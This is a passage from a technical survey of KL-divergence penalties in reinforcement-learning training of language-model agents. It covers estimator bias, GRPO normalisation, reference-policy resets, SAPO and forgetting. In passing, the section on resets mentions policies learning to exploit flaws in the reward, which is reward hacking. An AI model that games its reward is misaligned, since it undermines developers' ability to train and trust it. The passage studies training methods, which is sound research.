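The factor $\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi$ turns an average over the policy's actions into an average over the reference's, so the result is the gradient of the reversed divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$. When the squared estimate is used in the loss, its gradient is $d\,\nabla \log \pi(a \mid s)$, which averages to exactly the gradient of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$, even though the estimate's value is biased.

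In the search example, let the parameter be the log-odds of searching. The correct gradient is then 0.430, and the six combinations give the following averages:

| Estimate | In the reward | In the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.430 | 0 |
| Squared | 0.087 | 0.430 |
| Variance-reduced | 0.030 | 0.400 |

The variance-reduced estimate in the loss gives close to the correct gradient here, but the correct and reversed divergences penalise different changes. Suppose the reference searches 1 per cent of the time and the policy 50 per cent. The correct gradient is 1.15 and the reversed one 0.49, so the reversed penalty is too weak against a new behaviour. If the reference searches 20 per cent of the time and the policy 99 per cent, the correct gradient is 0.06 and the reversed one 0.79. The reversed gradient is larger in this case because the policy has almost stopped answering from memory.

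Reversing the divergence also changes the best policy to $\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}/(\lambda - r)$, where $\lambda$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. In the earlier example of a model that writes either a right or a wrong answer, with a 50/50 reference and $\beta = 0.25$, the share of right answers is 98 per cent under the intended objective and 89 per cent under the reversed one.

Tang and Munos consider the reversed penalty a bug. Multiplying the extra term $\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi - 1$ by any constant leaves the estimate's average unchanged but multiplies the expected gradient by the same constant. The term was meant only to reduce noise, but its coefficient determines the strength of the whole penalty. A paper by Yifan Zhang and colleagues from the same period instead discusses the reversed divergence as a possible design. Tang and Munos use "reverse" for $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\,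 \pi)$, while most of the later papers use it for $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$.

### What a search costs in later turns

Summing the correct KL gradient at each token omits part of the gradient of the trajectory KL, because an early action also affects which histories the agent reaches, and the policy may be far from the reference at some of them. Tang and Munos derive the full gradient for a single response, and the same derivation applies to agents.

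Treat the whole trajectory as one action and apply the correct gradient for a single decision. This multiplies the sum of all the log-ratios by $\nabla \log p_\pi(\tau)$. The environment kernel does not depend on the parameters, so $\nabla \log p_\pi(\tau)$ is the sum of $\nabla \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$ over action tokens. Multiplying out gives a term for every pair of action tokens. A token cannot affect log-ratios that came before it, so those terms average zero, and the rest form what Tang and Munos call the *cumulative* estimate:

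$$\nabla\, \mathrm{KL}(p_\pi \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p_\pi}\Big[\sum_t \Big(\sum_{u \ge t} d_u\Big)\, \nabla \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\Big].$$

Both sums run over the action tokens of all turns. A token-level loss keeps only the terms with $u = t$, even when it uses the squared estimate.

In the search example, a search misses with probability 0.3, and the policy's divergence from the reference after a miss is 0.511 nats. Searching therefore adds $0.3 \times 0.511 \approx 0.153$ nats of later divergence on average, while answering at once adds none. The search probability changes with its log-odds at a rate of $0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.24$, so the full gradient for the first decision is $0.430 + 0.24 \times 0.153 \approx 0.467$. A loss-side penalty discourages the agent from retrying too often after a miss, but it omits the 0.153 nats from the gradient for the decision to search.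 A reward-side penalty includes them because the retry's log-ratio lowers the first query's return.

It does so only on average. After a miss, the policy searches again half the time, which adds a log-ratio of 1.609 to the first search's penalty, and otherwise gives up, which subtracts 0.588. After a useful passage the log-ratio is zero, so the penalty doesn't change. The mean over many searches is 0.153. Longer trajectories usually make this noise worse. Tang and Munos reduce it either by dropping the earlier log-ratios, as above, or by subtracting the mean total of the other trajectories in the batch. PPO subtracts the prediction of a value network, which then has to predict later penalties as well as the reward.

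Summing over the vocabulary at each position, instead of relying on one sampled token, also removes noise. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) computes this sum exactly for the most likely tokens and samples from the rest with a correcting weight. It proves that the value and gradient are both unbiased at a given position. If the result goes only into the loss, however, the gradient still omits each token's effect on later turns.

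### Why GRPO can't simply move the penalty

Moving the penalty into the reward works less well in GRPO because each tool call receives the advantage of the trajectory's final outcome, as *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) notes. If the reward includes the total log-ratio, every token shares that total too, so the penalty is the same for a query that led to a large divergence and one that came after the divergence.

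GRPO's normalisation within each group also changes the strength of the penalty. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that with rewards of 1 and 0, dividing by the standard deviation makes GRPO maximise $2 \arcsin \sqrt{p}$ instead of the success rate $p$. Its slope is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 2 at a success rate of 50 per cent and about 10 at 1 per cent. A penalty inside the reward goes through the same normalisation, so its effective coefficient varies from prompt to prompt.

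The distortion is greatest when all attempts in a group fail. Their rewards then differ only in the penalty, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels $\beta$, apart from any small constant in the denominator. An attempt that diverged slightly more than the others can get as large a negative advantage as a wrong answer normally does. Such groups would be common on hard agent tasks. At a success rate of 15 per cent, 44 per cent of groups of five contain no success.

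Yao and colleagues compute the group statistics and the advantage from the task reward alone, then subtract $\beta$ times the sum of log-ratios from the current token onwards. For an agent, that sum has to skip observation tokens. The method, FRPO, needs no value network or extra passes through the model. With Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, it solved more mathematics problems within 16 attempts than versions with a loss-side penalty. Its outputs were also more varied and its policy drifted less. Putting the penalty in the reward before normalisation led to the collapse that their analysis predicted.

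Some versions of GRPO avoid part of the problem. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), DeepSeek's technical report on an open model, describes a version that subtracts the group's mean reward without dividing by the standard deviation. Without that division, a penalty in the reward would keep its intended strength, although the tokens would still share one total.

### Close to the reference and far from it

Tang and Munos first tested their single-decision results on a choice among 100 actions, using four samples per gradient step and repeating each experiment 100 times. In one test, the policy started away from the reference and was trained only to reduce the divergence. The correct gradient reduced it, and the variance-reduced estimate in the loss reduced it more slowly. The plain estimate in the loss increased the divergence, probably because its steps were random. They then added a reward and started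 the policy at the reference. The correct gradient moved the policy towards the known optimum, and the policy got closer when they raised the number of samples to 16 and 64. The variance-reduced loss instead moved it to the optimum of the reversed objective.

The difference was hard to see in ordinary language-model training. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 7,500 mathematics problems. At $\beta = 0.001$, the variance-reduced loss and the correct gradient reached similar rewards at similar divergences. They attribute this to the two divergences being almost equal while the policy stays near the reference. The plain estimate in the loss was the least efficient at every $\beta$ because it imposes no penalty.

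They then trained the 8B model to imitate a 70B one, with the divergence from the larger model as the only objective. The variance-reduced token-level loss made little progress, while the correct token-level gradient reduced the divergence. The full sequence gradient reduced it faster, and each of the two noise-reduction methods improved on that. This test is demanding because the two models start far apart. An agent usually starts training at its reference, and would need a long run or a weak penalty to move that far from it.

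For agents, the penalty depends on the number of turns as well as the KL divergence at each turn. At $\beta = 0.001$, the 0.153 nats in the search example give a penalty of 0.00015 against a reward of 1, so leaving them out makes no practical difference. If one search led to ten more turns at 2 nats each, the omitted penalty would be 20 nats, or 0.02 after multiplying by $\beta$. At $\beta = 0.1$, the same 20 nats would give a penalty of 2, twice the reward for a correct answer. The full objective would then favour stopping early in many cases where a token-level loss would not.

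### Four combinations in training

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, compared the plain and variance-reduced estimates in both positions. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the MATH dataset, with fresh data for each update and $\beta$ between 0.05 and 1.

| Estimate and position | Gradient of the trajectory KL | Result in training |
|---|---|---|
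| Plain, in the reward | Correct | Stable |
| Plain, in the loss | Zero on average | Unstable at several values of $\beta$ |
| Variance-reduced, in the reward | Biased | Partial or complete collapse at every $\beta$ |
| Variance-reduced, in the loss | Biased | Stable |

They attribute the collapse to bias and noise, but the single-decision formula suggests a more specific cause. The two terms for the variance-reduced estimate add up to the correct gradient, so putting the estimate in the reward gives the correct gradient minus the reversed one. These two gradients nearly cancel when the policy is near the reference, as in the 0.030 of the earlier table. For the policy that searches 99 per cent of the time against a reference of 20 per cent, the result is $0.06 - 0.79 = -0.73$. Because the result is negative, the penalty pushes the policy to search even more, moving it further from the reference.

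Of the two stable versions, the plain estimate in the reward gave better results. With Qwen at $\beta = 0.05$, the average relative gain was 6.21 per cent on two mathematics tests and 19.06 per cent on college physics, chemistry and biology questions. With Llama, the gain was larger in mathematics (15.94 per cent) than in the sciences (3.65 per cent). Using the variance-reduced estimate in both the reward and the loss, which also gives an unbiased gradient, beat using it in the loss alone.

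These comparisons support the reward-side penalty but don't show why it helps. The two versions can keep the policy at different distances from the reference even at the same $\beta$, so the correct gradient may not be the only cause of the gains. Shah and colleagues also measured the models' entropy and the reversed divergence, and concluded that neither explained the difference. The penalty often lowered scores. Smaller values of $\beta$ gave better results, and in another experiment, on predicting code output, training with no penalty did best. All the tasks in these experiments were single responses without tools, so they did not test how a tool call affects the penalty on later turns.

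Results are mixed for diffusion language models, which fill in a text over several passes instead of writing it from left to right. In *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025), the variance-reduced estimate was unstable, the plain one fell to large negative values, and training was smooth only with the squared one. *MDPO* (2025) found little difference between the squared and variance-reduced estimates in preliminary experiments and chose the squared one because it is simpler to compute.

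### Data from the old policy

The formulas so far assume that the current policy generated the data, which holds only for the first gradient step on each batch. According to PyTorch's documentation for *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, the variance-reduced estimate is unbiased only on tokens sampled from the policy it scores. On other tokens, it does not estimate the KL divergence in either direction.

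Suppose the old policy searched with probability 0.5 and the current one searches with probability 0.6, a ratio of 1.2, which is the usual clipping limit. On the old policy's data, the plain estimate averages 0.203 nats and the variance-reduced one averages 0.369, while the true value is 0.382. If the plain estimate is used in the loss, its expected gradient is also no longer zero. It becomes $\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_{\text{old}}}[\nabla \log \pi(a \mid s)]$, so minimising the loss makes the old policy's actions less likely, regardless of the reference policy. This may be why Shah and colleagues found the plain estimate more unstable on older data.

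*DeepSeek-V3.2* corrects the variance-reduced estimate by multiplying it by the ratio of the current policy to the old one:

$$\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)} \Big(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)}{\pi(a \mid s)} - 1 - \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)}{\pi(a \mid s)}\Big).$$

The ratio corrects for how often the old policy chose each action. It also depends on the parameters, so differentiating it restores the term that a loss-side penalty normally lacks. The gradient of the whole expression simplifies to $\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{old}}}\, d\, \nabla \log \pi$, and its average over the old policy's actions is the gradient of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$ at that history. The correction therefore matters even on the first step, when the ratio equals 1. It fails if the software treats the ratio as a constant, because that drops the ratio's derivative.

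DeepSeek says it made the change for stability. The gradient of the uncorrected estimate gives a sampled token the weight $1 - \pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi$, which has no lower limit. If the reference gives the token a probability of 0.1 and the policy gives it 0.001, the weight is −99, and one rare token can dominate an update. With the correction and an importance-sampling ratio of 1, the weight is $\ln 0.01 \approx -4.6$. DeepSeek used this method in a training stage that combined agent, reasoning and general tasks. It also found that the best penalty strength varied by domain, and that mathematics could do better with a weak penalty or none.

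The corrected estimate is unbiased for the divergence at a given history, but the trajectory KL requires more than that. In the search example, the estimate gives 0.430 for the first decision and still omits the later penalty. The old policy also reaches a miss with probability $0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.15$, compared with 0.18 under the current policy, so the retry decision gets too little weight in the data. A full correction would multiply the ratios of all the action tokens up to that point. The environment's factors cancel from this product, as they do from the ratio to the reference, but the product can still become very large. For example, a ratio of 1.01 at each of 500 tokens gives a product of about 145. Shah and colleagues note that in practice a reward-side penalty gets a separate ratio at each token, as the rest of the advantage does, while standard GRPO applies no ratio to its KL term.

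Neither version gives the exact gradient on old data, but both can stabilise training. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on arithmetic puzzles with a system that generates data and updates the model at the same time, so the data lagged behind the policy. Training was unstable without a penalty, but with $\beta = 0.005$, both the plain estimate in the reward and the variance-reduced one in the loss kept it stable. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics with similarly delayed data, the plain estimate in the reward again scored higher on every test.

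## Choosing the reference policy

A developer who uses a KL penalty must choose a checkpoint as the reference, which determines which behaviour incurs no penalty. They must also decide whether and when to replace that checkpoint during training, since this determines whether the penalty limits how far the policy moves over the whole run or only between replacements.

### The base model and the cost of tool syntax

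The pretrained base model is the broadest reference policy available. A KL penalty towards it favours keeping everything the model learned in pretraining, without adding habits from later fine-tuning. It is a weaker choice for agents because it rarely produces text in the format they need. Jin and colleagues used only instruction-tuned models for their prompting baselines because base models failed to follow the instructions.

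KL divergence does not distinguish between a change in what the agent does and a change in how it writes it down. Suppose the reference decides to search half the time, but writes the query in the syntax the software accepts in only 1 per cent of those cases. Otherwise it announces the search in ordinary prose and nothing happens. Training moves the policy to searching 80 per cent of the time, with valid syntax in 99 per cent of searches. The divergence splits into a part for the decision and a part for the syntax:

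$$0.193 + 0.8 \times 4.503 \approx 3.80 \text{ nats}.$$

The syntax accounts for 95 per cent of the total, but the change that matters to a user is that the agent searches more often.

With a large enough $\beta$, the syntax also affects whether the agent searches at all. Let a valid search have an expected reward of 0.9, an answer from memory 0.5, and a search the software can't read 0. The recursion for the optimal policy then gives the following results at $\beta = 0.1$ for two references that both search half the time:

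| Reference's probability of valid syntax, given a search | Soft value of searching | Soft value of answering from memory | Best policy searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.44 | 0.50 | 36% of the time |
| 90% | 0.89 | 0.50 | 98% of the time |

With the first reference policy, the best policy mostly answers from memory, even though searching would give a much higher reward. At $\beta = 0.001$, the coefficient used in *Search-R1*, unfamiliar syntax lowers the value of a search by only 0.005, and the best policy almost always searches.

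Most of this penalty probably falls on the first tool call in an episode. Once the history contains a valid call, the reference can copy its format and will give the next call a higher probability. An example call in the prompt has a similar effect from the start, since both models condition on the prompt. Software can also restrict both models to valid syntax once a call has begun. If it computes both models' probabilities after applying the restriction, any token that the syntax forces has probability 1 under both and adds nothing to the penalty.

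The reference also has to score histories it would rarely have reached. After five retrieved passages, a base model may give high probability to writing a sixth, because such a document would usually continue that way. A sensible next query then gets a large log-ratio. This penalty reflects the reference's poor fit to agent transcripts more than any fault in the policy.

### A model trained on tool-use demonstrations

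Supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations fixes the syntax problem before reinforcement learning begins. Xiong and colleagues trained their mathematics models on 510,000 solutions that Mixtral-8x7B, an open model, had written with a Python interpreter. They masked the interpreter's messages and used the fine-tuned model as both the starting policy and the first reference.

Fine-tuning on demonstrations accounted for much of the final accuracy. After 100 steps of fine-tuning, Gemma-1.1-it-7B scored 50.8 per cent on GSM8K, and one round of multi-turn DPO raised this to 57.8. After three passes through the demonstrations, the same model started at 77.5 and reached 81.5 after one round. Models given two or three passes also gained more from three rounds of DPO (7.1 and 6.4 points) than the model given one pass (5.5 points). The starting policy changed along with the reference, so we can't tell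 from this experiment how much the reference itself contributed.

The comparison of base and instruction-tuned models in *Search-R1* has the same limitation. Instruction-tuned models started with higher training rewards and learned faster, but both kinds ended with similar rewards. On the test sets, the 7B base model scored higher under PPO (0.431 against 0.385) and the instruction-tuned one scored higher under GRPO (0.396 against 0.350). Because $\beta$ was only 0.001, the starting weights are more likely than the penalty to have caused these differences.

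A fine-tuned reference preserves the habits in its demonstrations, good and bad. If the demonstrator never retried a failed search, the reference will give retries a low probability and the penalty will discourage them. The reference also can't protect anything fine-tuning has already erased, because the penalty measures distance from the fine-tuned checkpoint, not the base model.

### A fixed reference or a new one each round

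Xiong and colleagues treat the choice of reference as a way to control the level of regularisation. If the reference stays at the initial policy $\pi_0$, training searches for the best policy near $\pi_0$ in every round. If the reference is instead the policy from the previous round, the penalty limits how far the policy moves in each round, but it can still move far from $\pi_0$ over many rounds. They compare updating the reference in this way to mirror descent, an optimisation method that repeatedly takes a regularised step from the current point, and describe it as optimising the reward with no regularisation.

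If the reference is reset to the latest policy after each round, *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that, for a single response with an exact solution at each round, the policy after $k$ rounds is the one that the original reference would give with $\beta/k$ in place of $\beta$.

The same holds for an agent, even with random observations. The first round's solution $\pi_1$ satisfies $\beta \sum_h \log(\pi_1/\pi_0) = r(\tau) - V_1(x) - C$, where $C$ is the luck term. Under any policy in the same environment, $C$ averages zero. Writing $p_0$ and $p_1$ for the trajectory distributions of $\pi_0$ and $\pi_1$, the second round's objective for a prompt $x$ is therefore

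$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p_\pi \,\|\, p_1) = 2\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p_\pi \,\|\, p_0) - V_1(x).$$

The last term does not depend on $\pi$, so the best policy is the same as with a fixed $\pi_0$ and a coefficient of $\beta/2$. Repeating the argument gives a coefficient of $\beta/k$.

As an example, take a model that starts with a 10 per cent chance of choosing the correct one of two actions, with rewards of 1 and 0 and $\beta = 1$:

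| Round | Probability of the correct action | KL from the previous round (nats) | KL from the start (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 45% | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 69% | 0.12 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 86% | 0.08 | 1.58 |
| 5 | 94% | 0.04 | 1.96 |

The best policy would stay at 23 per cent under a fixed reference, however long training continued. When the reference is updated, the policy moves by at most 0.12 nats in any round, but after five rounds it is almost 2 nats from where it began.

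In their 2024 ablation, Xiong and colleagues trained Gemma-1.1-it-7B for three rounds at $\beta = 0.1$ with each kind of reference:

| Model | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 77.5% | 46.1% |
| Multi-turn DPO, fixed reference | 79.9% | 48.0% |
| Multi-turn DPO, updated reference | 83.9% | 51.2% |

They suspect that the updated reference did better because checking answers gives a more accurate reward than a learned score does for chat, and because only a small fraction of possible outputs are correct, which makes diversity less valuable.

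The gap is large, but it may not come entirely from the reference. Both versions use the same reference in the first round, and after that round the updated version had already reached 81.5 and 49.1 per cent, better than the fixed version's final scores. A tighter limit would explain slower progress in later rounds, but not a worse result than the first round alone. Variation between runs or an interaction with the DPO loss may have contributed. The ablation also has no fixed-reference run with a smaller $\beta$. By the argument above, a fair comparison after three rounds would use a coefficient of about 0.033.

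Updating the reference also made the model's outputs less varied. Diversity fell quickly, while the share of correct trajectories rose from 47 per cent in the first round to 76 per cent in the last. DPO needs both good and bad attempts to form pairs, so Xiong and colleagues compensated by drawing a third of the attempts from the previous round's model. Without this, MATH accuracy was 49.5 per cent instead of 51.2. Both tests resemble the training problems, so they don't measure what the model lost elsewhere by moving further from its starting point.

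### Resets during a long run

In a long reinforcement-learning run, a fixed reference can stall progress. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that the KL term may come to dominate the loss as training continues, shrinking the policy updates. It addresses this by periodically replacing the reference with a recent snapshot of the policy and reinitialising the optimiser's state. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, describes the same technique in Prolonged Reinforcement Learning (ProRL), a method designed for runs that stall after a few hundred steps.

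If every stage reached its exact optimum, resetting the reference policy would be equivalent to gradually reducing $\beta$. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* tests this by comparing resets with a lower coefficient. The two methods scored the same on the learned reward model, as the theory predicts, but resets gave a significantly higher true reward, which the learned model only approximates. The formula for the optimum can't explain that difference, so the path that training takes to the optimum must matter.

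Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, give one reason why the path matters. They measure a model's *coverage* by how many samples it needs, on average, to produce an optimal response. A policy can raise its average reward by favouring a decent response while making the best response rarer. The policy then has little chance of finding the best response again, because the training signal comes from its own samples.

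They prove that this can happen to REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method from which PPO and GRPO descend. In their constructed example, the base model needs at most six samples on average to find the best response. The average reward rises throughout training, but the number of samples needed grows exponentially in $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the shortfall in reward that the developer will accept. Training recovers only after exponentially many steps. Penalising divergence from the base model doesn't prevent the collapse, because the penalty has to be weak to allow a nearly optimal policy, and a weak penalty counteracts the collapse only after the best response has become extremely rare.

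Resetting the reference avoids this trade-off, because each stage can use a strong penalty and still leave room for later stages to go further. Huang and colleagues prove that, for models that learn a linear layer on top of fixed features, the resources such methods need to converge depend on the base model's coverage. Their theorem covers single responses, so it doesn't establish the same result for agents. Something similar could happen, though, to an agent that learns to answer from memory before it has learned to search well, since each search it skips is a lost chance to learn what a good search looks like.

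After the reference is reset to the current policy, the KL penalty discourages the policy from moving away from whatever it has learned, including any exploit of a flaw in the reward. The logged KL also drops to zero at each reset, so a developer who wants to know the total drift also has to score some trajectories under the original checkpoint.

An averaged reference replaces these jumps with a gradual change. After every training step, the software moves the reference's weights a small fraction of the way towards the policy's. If the fraction is 1 per cent and the policy moves at a steady rate, the reference trails the policy by about 100 steps. The penalty then limits how fast the policy changes over that period, but not how far it moves over the whole of training.

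### SAPO and drift from the old policy

If a developer replaced the reference after every batch, it would be the same model as the old policy. The KL penalty would then limit each update, as clipping does, but not the total drift.

*Improving Search Agent with One Line of Code* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds such a penalty to GRPO for search agents, in a method called Search Agent Policy Optimization (SAPO). The method was a response to a failure that Jin and colleagues had also observed, in which the reward collapses after many GRPO steps. When Li and colleagues trained *Search-R1* with GRPO, the ratios of the current policy to the old one stayed near 1 at first and then fell sharply. The share of clipped tokens rose, and the reward deteriorated.

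They trace the collapse to tokens that appear in successful trajectories but have become less likely. A good query in a failed attempt gets that attempt's negative advantage, and the resulting update can also make similar queries in successful attempts less likely. Clipping doesn't help such a token recover. If its advantage is positive and its ratio $\rho_t$ has dropped to 0.01, the gradient still pushes its probability up, but it is scaled by $\rho_t$ and so has only 1 per cent of its usual strength.

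For each action token, SAPO adds this term to the objective that training maximises:

$$\begin{cases} 0.1\,\log \rho_t & \text{if } \rho_t < 1 \text{ and } \hat{A}_t > 0,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The logarithm is negative when the ratio is below 1, so the term acts as a penalty. Its gradient is $0.1\,\nabla \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$ however small the ratio becomes. At a ratio of 0.01 and an advantage of 1, this is ten times as large as the gradient of the ordinary GRPO term.

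Li and colleagues describe the term as the divergence of the current policy from the old one. However, the two conditions exclude tokens whose probability has risen, so the term is not a KL divergence in either direction. Without the conditions, its average over the old policy's data would be $-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{old}} \,\|\, \pi)$, which has the two policies in the opposite order from their description.

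The expected product of ratios over a trajectory is exactly 1 at any length when taken over the old policy's data, so their explanation of why the problem is worse for agents also needs correcting, since it models that expectation as shrinking exponentially with the number of tool-call tokens. The concern about long episodes remains reasonable, because the product for a typical trajectory can still shrink towards zero while a few trajectories with very large products keep the average at 1.

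SAPO scored a mean of 0.442 on the seven question-answering datasets with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The headline gain of 10.6 points is relative to the 0.336 that Jin and colleagues published for the same model with GRPO. Li and colleagues also retrained that baseline in their own set-up, with the same 300 steps, five attempts per question and a reward based on word overlap with the reference answer:

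| Version | Mean exact match | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.388 | |
| With the penalty on every action token | 0.398 | +0.010 |
| Only where the ratio is below 1 | 0.417 | +0.019 |
| Only where the advantage is also positive (SAPO) | 0.429 | +0.012 |

Without the other differences between the set-ups, which account for more than half of the headline gain, the gain is therefore 4.1 points. The last step in the table is about as large as the difference between SAPO's two scores for the same model, 0.429 and 0.442, so it is weak evidence for the second condition. The overall gain is better supported, because SAPO also raised the mean from 0.305 to 0.366 with the base Llama-3.2-3B and from 0.322 to 0.422 with the instruction-tuned version.

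With a threshold of 1, the penalty applies as soon as a token becomes less likely than it was. Li and colleagues tried applying it only after a larger drop, and accuracy fell to 0.425 with a threshold of 0.8 and to 0.418 with 0.6. A threshold of 1.2 gave 0.434.

### Distance from the start and forgetting

The main argument for keeping the original checkpoint as the reference is that a model that moves far from it may lose other abilities. *RL's Razor* (2025) reports that the KL divergence between the fine-tuned and the base model, measured on the new task, predicts how much the model forgets. One experiment uses images of handwritten digits and accepts any even digit as a correct label for an even number, so many solutions are equally accurate but lie at different distances from the starting model. Forgetting followed the same curve against KL divergence whether the researchers used reinforcement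 learning or supervised fine-tuning. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives an $R^2$ of 0.96 for the relationship.

*Retaining by Doing* (2025) finds a much weaker connection. Across its language models, training methods and datasets, the correlation between divergence and the drop in performance on other tasks was 0.52 ($R^2$ of about 0.27). Reinforcement learning with GRPO produced smaller divergences and less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, but a larger divergence did not always go with more forgetting. The paper also notes that the evidence in *RL's Razor* comes mostly from synthetic tasks. *Retaining by Doing* estimated divergence from only 100 examples, which would weaken the correlation somewhat.

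*Retaining by Doing* also writes the predictor as $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi)$, the reverse of the usual penalty, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$. When the policy stops doing something the starting model did, the usual penalty stays bounded, as in the earlier case of an agent that always searches, while the reversed divergence becomes infinite. The usual penalty therefore does fairly little to discourage the kind of change that looks most like forgetting.

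Divergence on the new task may also predict harm to the model's other abilities less well for an agent than for a classifier. In the syntax example, 3.6 of the 3.8 nats came from learning to write a valid tool call. Learning this probably does little harm to those abilities, but it adds to the divergence just as a harmful change would.

Neither paper shows that an explicit penalty is necessary. *RL's Razor* argues that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the starting model because it learns from the model's own outputs. *Retaining by Doing* supports this in part, since supervised fine-tuning on outputs from a GRPO-trained model also reduced forgetting. If learning from such data already keeps the policy close to the starting model, a penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 may add little protection against forgetting.

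### Training without a reference

Setting $\beta$ to zero removes the reference. Zou and colleagues drop the penalty, citing recent practice, and restrict their method to rule-based outcome rewards. Dropping the penalty saves memory and compute, because a frozen reference with 30 billion parameters takes up about 60 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter and has to score every trajectory.

Work on agents falls on both sides, and several projects change the coefficient by model, by domain or during training:

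| Work | Penalty towards a reference | Evidence about the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues, search | $\beta = 0.001$ | GRPO's reward still collapsed in long runs, while PPO stayed stable |
| Kakkar and colleagues, database queries | 0.005, then 0.001, then 0 | On a smaller model, accuracy was 2.09 points higher than with no penalty, and outputs stayed varied for longer |
| *DeepSeek-V3.2*, agent and reasoning tasks | Strength varies by domain | A weak penalty or none can work best for mathematics |
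| Song and colleagues, search | 0.0001 for Llama, 0 for Qwen | Different models, so no direct comparison |
| Shrivastava and colleagues, terminal use | None in the standard recipe | The main comparison varies the prediction loss instead |
| Li and colleagues, search | None in the stated objective | A penalty towards the old policy added 4.1 points |
| Zou and colleagues, research and other agent tasks | 0 | Gained 4.97 points over GRPO on research tasks by changing the update rule |

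Only Kakkar and colleagues compare agents trained with and without a reference penalty, and their result favours a small penalty that fades out. The successful runs without a penalty show that agents can learn without one, but not that removing it helped. Outside agent training, Shah and colleagues found that training without a penalty worked best when models learned to predict the output of code.

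Methods that drop the reference policy usually keep some other restraint. The survey lists clipping and changes to data sampling and normalisation. Zou and colleagues give each turn a target probability relative to the old policy. The push towards the target weakens as the policy approaches it and reverses if the policy overshoots. Such restraints make training more stable, but none pulls the policy back towards its original behaviour after hundreds of updates.

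These experiments mostly test the tasks that the agents trained for, or similar ones. This favours a weak penalty, because staying near the reference lowers performance on those tasks, while any benefit would appear on other tasks. An experiment could settle the choice by training the same agent with a fixed reference, with a reference that is reset during training, and with no reference, tuning $\beta$ separately for the first two, and testing abilities that the training never used. A developer who sets $\beta$ to zero can still measure drift without affecting training by keeping the starting checkpoint and occasionally using it to score a sample of trajectories.

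## Divergence limits per token, per turn and per trajectory

A developer who has chosen a reference policy still has to decide whether to measure divergence per token, per turn or per trajectory. Suppose an agent works for 50 turns and writes 400 tokens in each, or 20,000 action tokens in total. If its divergence from the reference averages 0.002 nats per token, the total is 0.8 nats per turn and 40 nats per trajectory. This policy would be far below a limit of 1 nat per token, slightly below a limit of 1 nat per turn, and far above a limit of 1 nat per trajectory.

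### Four ways to add up the same divergence

Let $K_h$ be the sum of the KL divergences at the action tokens of turn $h$, and $L_h$ the number of those tokens. The table shows four measures for an episode whose two turns are a 50-token tool call and a 950-token answer, each with $K_h = 1$ nat. The last column is for an episode that contains each turn twice.

| Measure | Formula | Two turns | Four turns |
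|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | $\sum_h K_h$ | 2 | 4 |
| Mean per token | $\sum_h K_h \big/ \sum_h L_h$ | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Mean per turn | $\frac{1}{H}\sum_h K_h$ | 1 | 1 |
| Mean over turns of each turn's token mean | $\frac{1}{H}\sum_h K_h / L_h$ | 0.0105 | 0.0105 |

The multi-turn objective and the usual PPO penalty for language models sum the per-token divergences, while GRPO implementations usually average them. *PI-Mem* (2026), which trains a model to answer questions about very long texts, averages over tokens. *Training One Model to Master Cross-Level Agentic Actions via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) averages over the tokens in each turn and then over turns, so a token in a 50-token turn gets 19 times the weight of one in a 950-token turn in the same trajectory.

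The KL term in that last formula depends on the history at the start of the turn. As written, it is the divergence of the whole turn, which is the third row of the table. Software that uses the per-token estimates usual in GRPO computes the fourth row instead. The two differ by a factor of 95 in the example, so a $\beta$ copied from one project to another can produce a much stronger or weaker penalty than the developer intended.

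A developer can also cap the divergence. A cap of $c$ on each turn requires $\mathrm{KL}(\pi(\cdot \mid s_h)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid s_h)) \le c$ at every history the agent can reach. A cap of $B$ on the total requires the trajectory KL, which is an average over trajectories, to be at most $B$. Caps at a smaller scale imply caps at larger ones. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* notes that a cap of $\delta$ on every token limits the divergence of a turn of at most $L_{\max}$ tokens to $L_{\max}\delta$, and the same argument limits $H$ turns to $H L_{\max}\delta$. The converse doesn't hold, because a policy can reach the cap for a whole trajectory in a single turn.

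### The cost of extra turns

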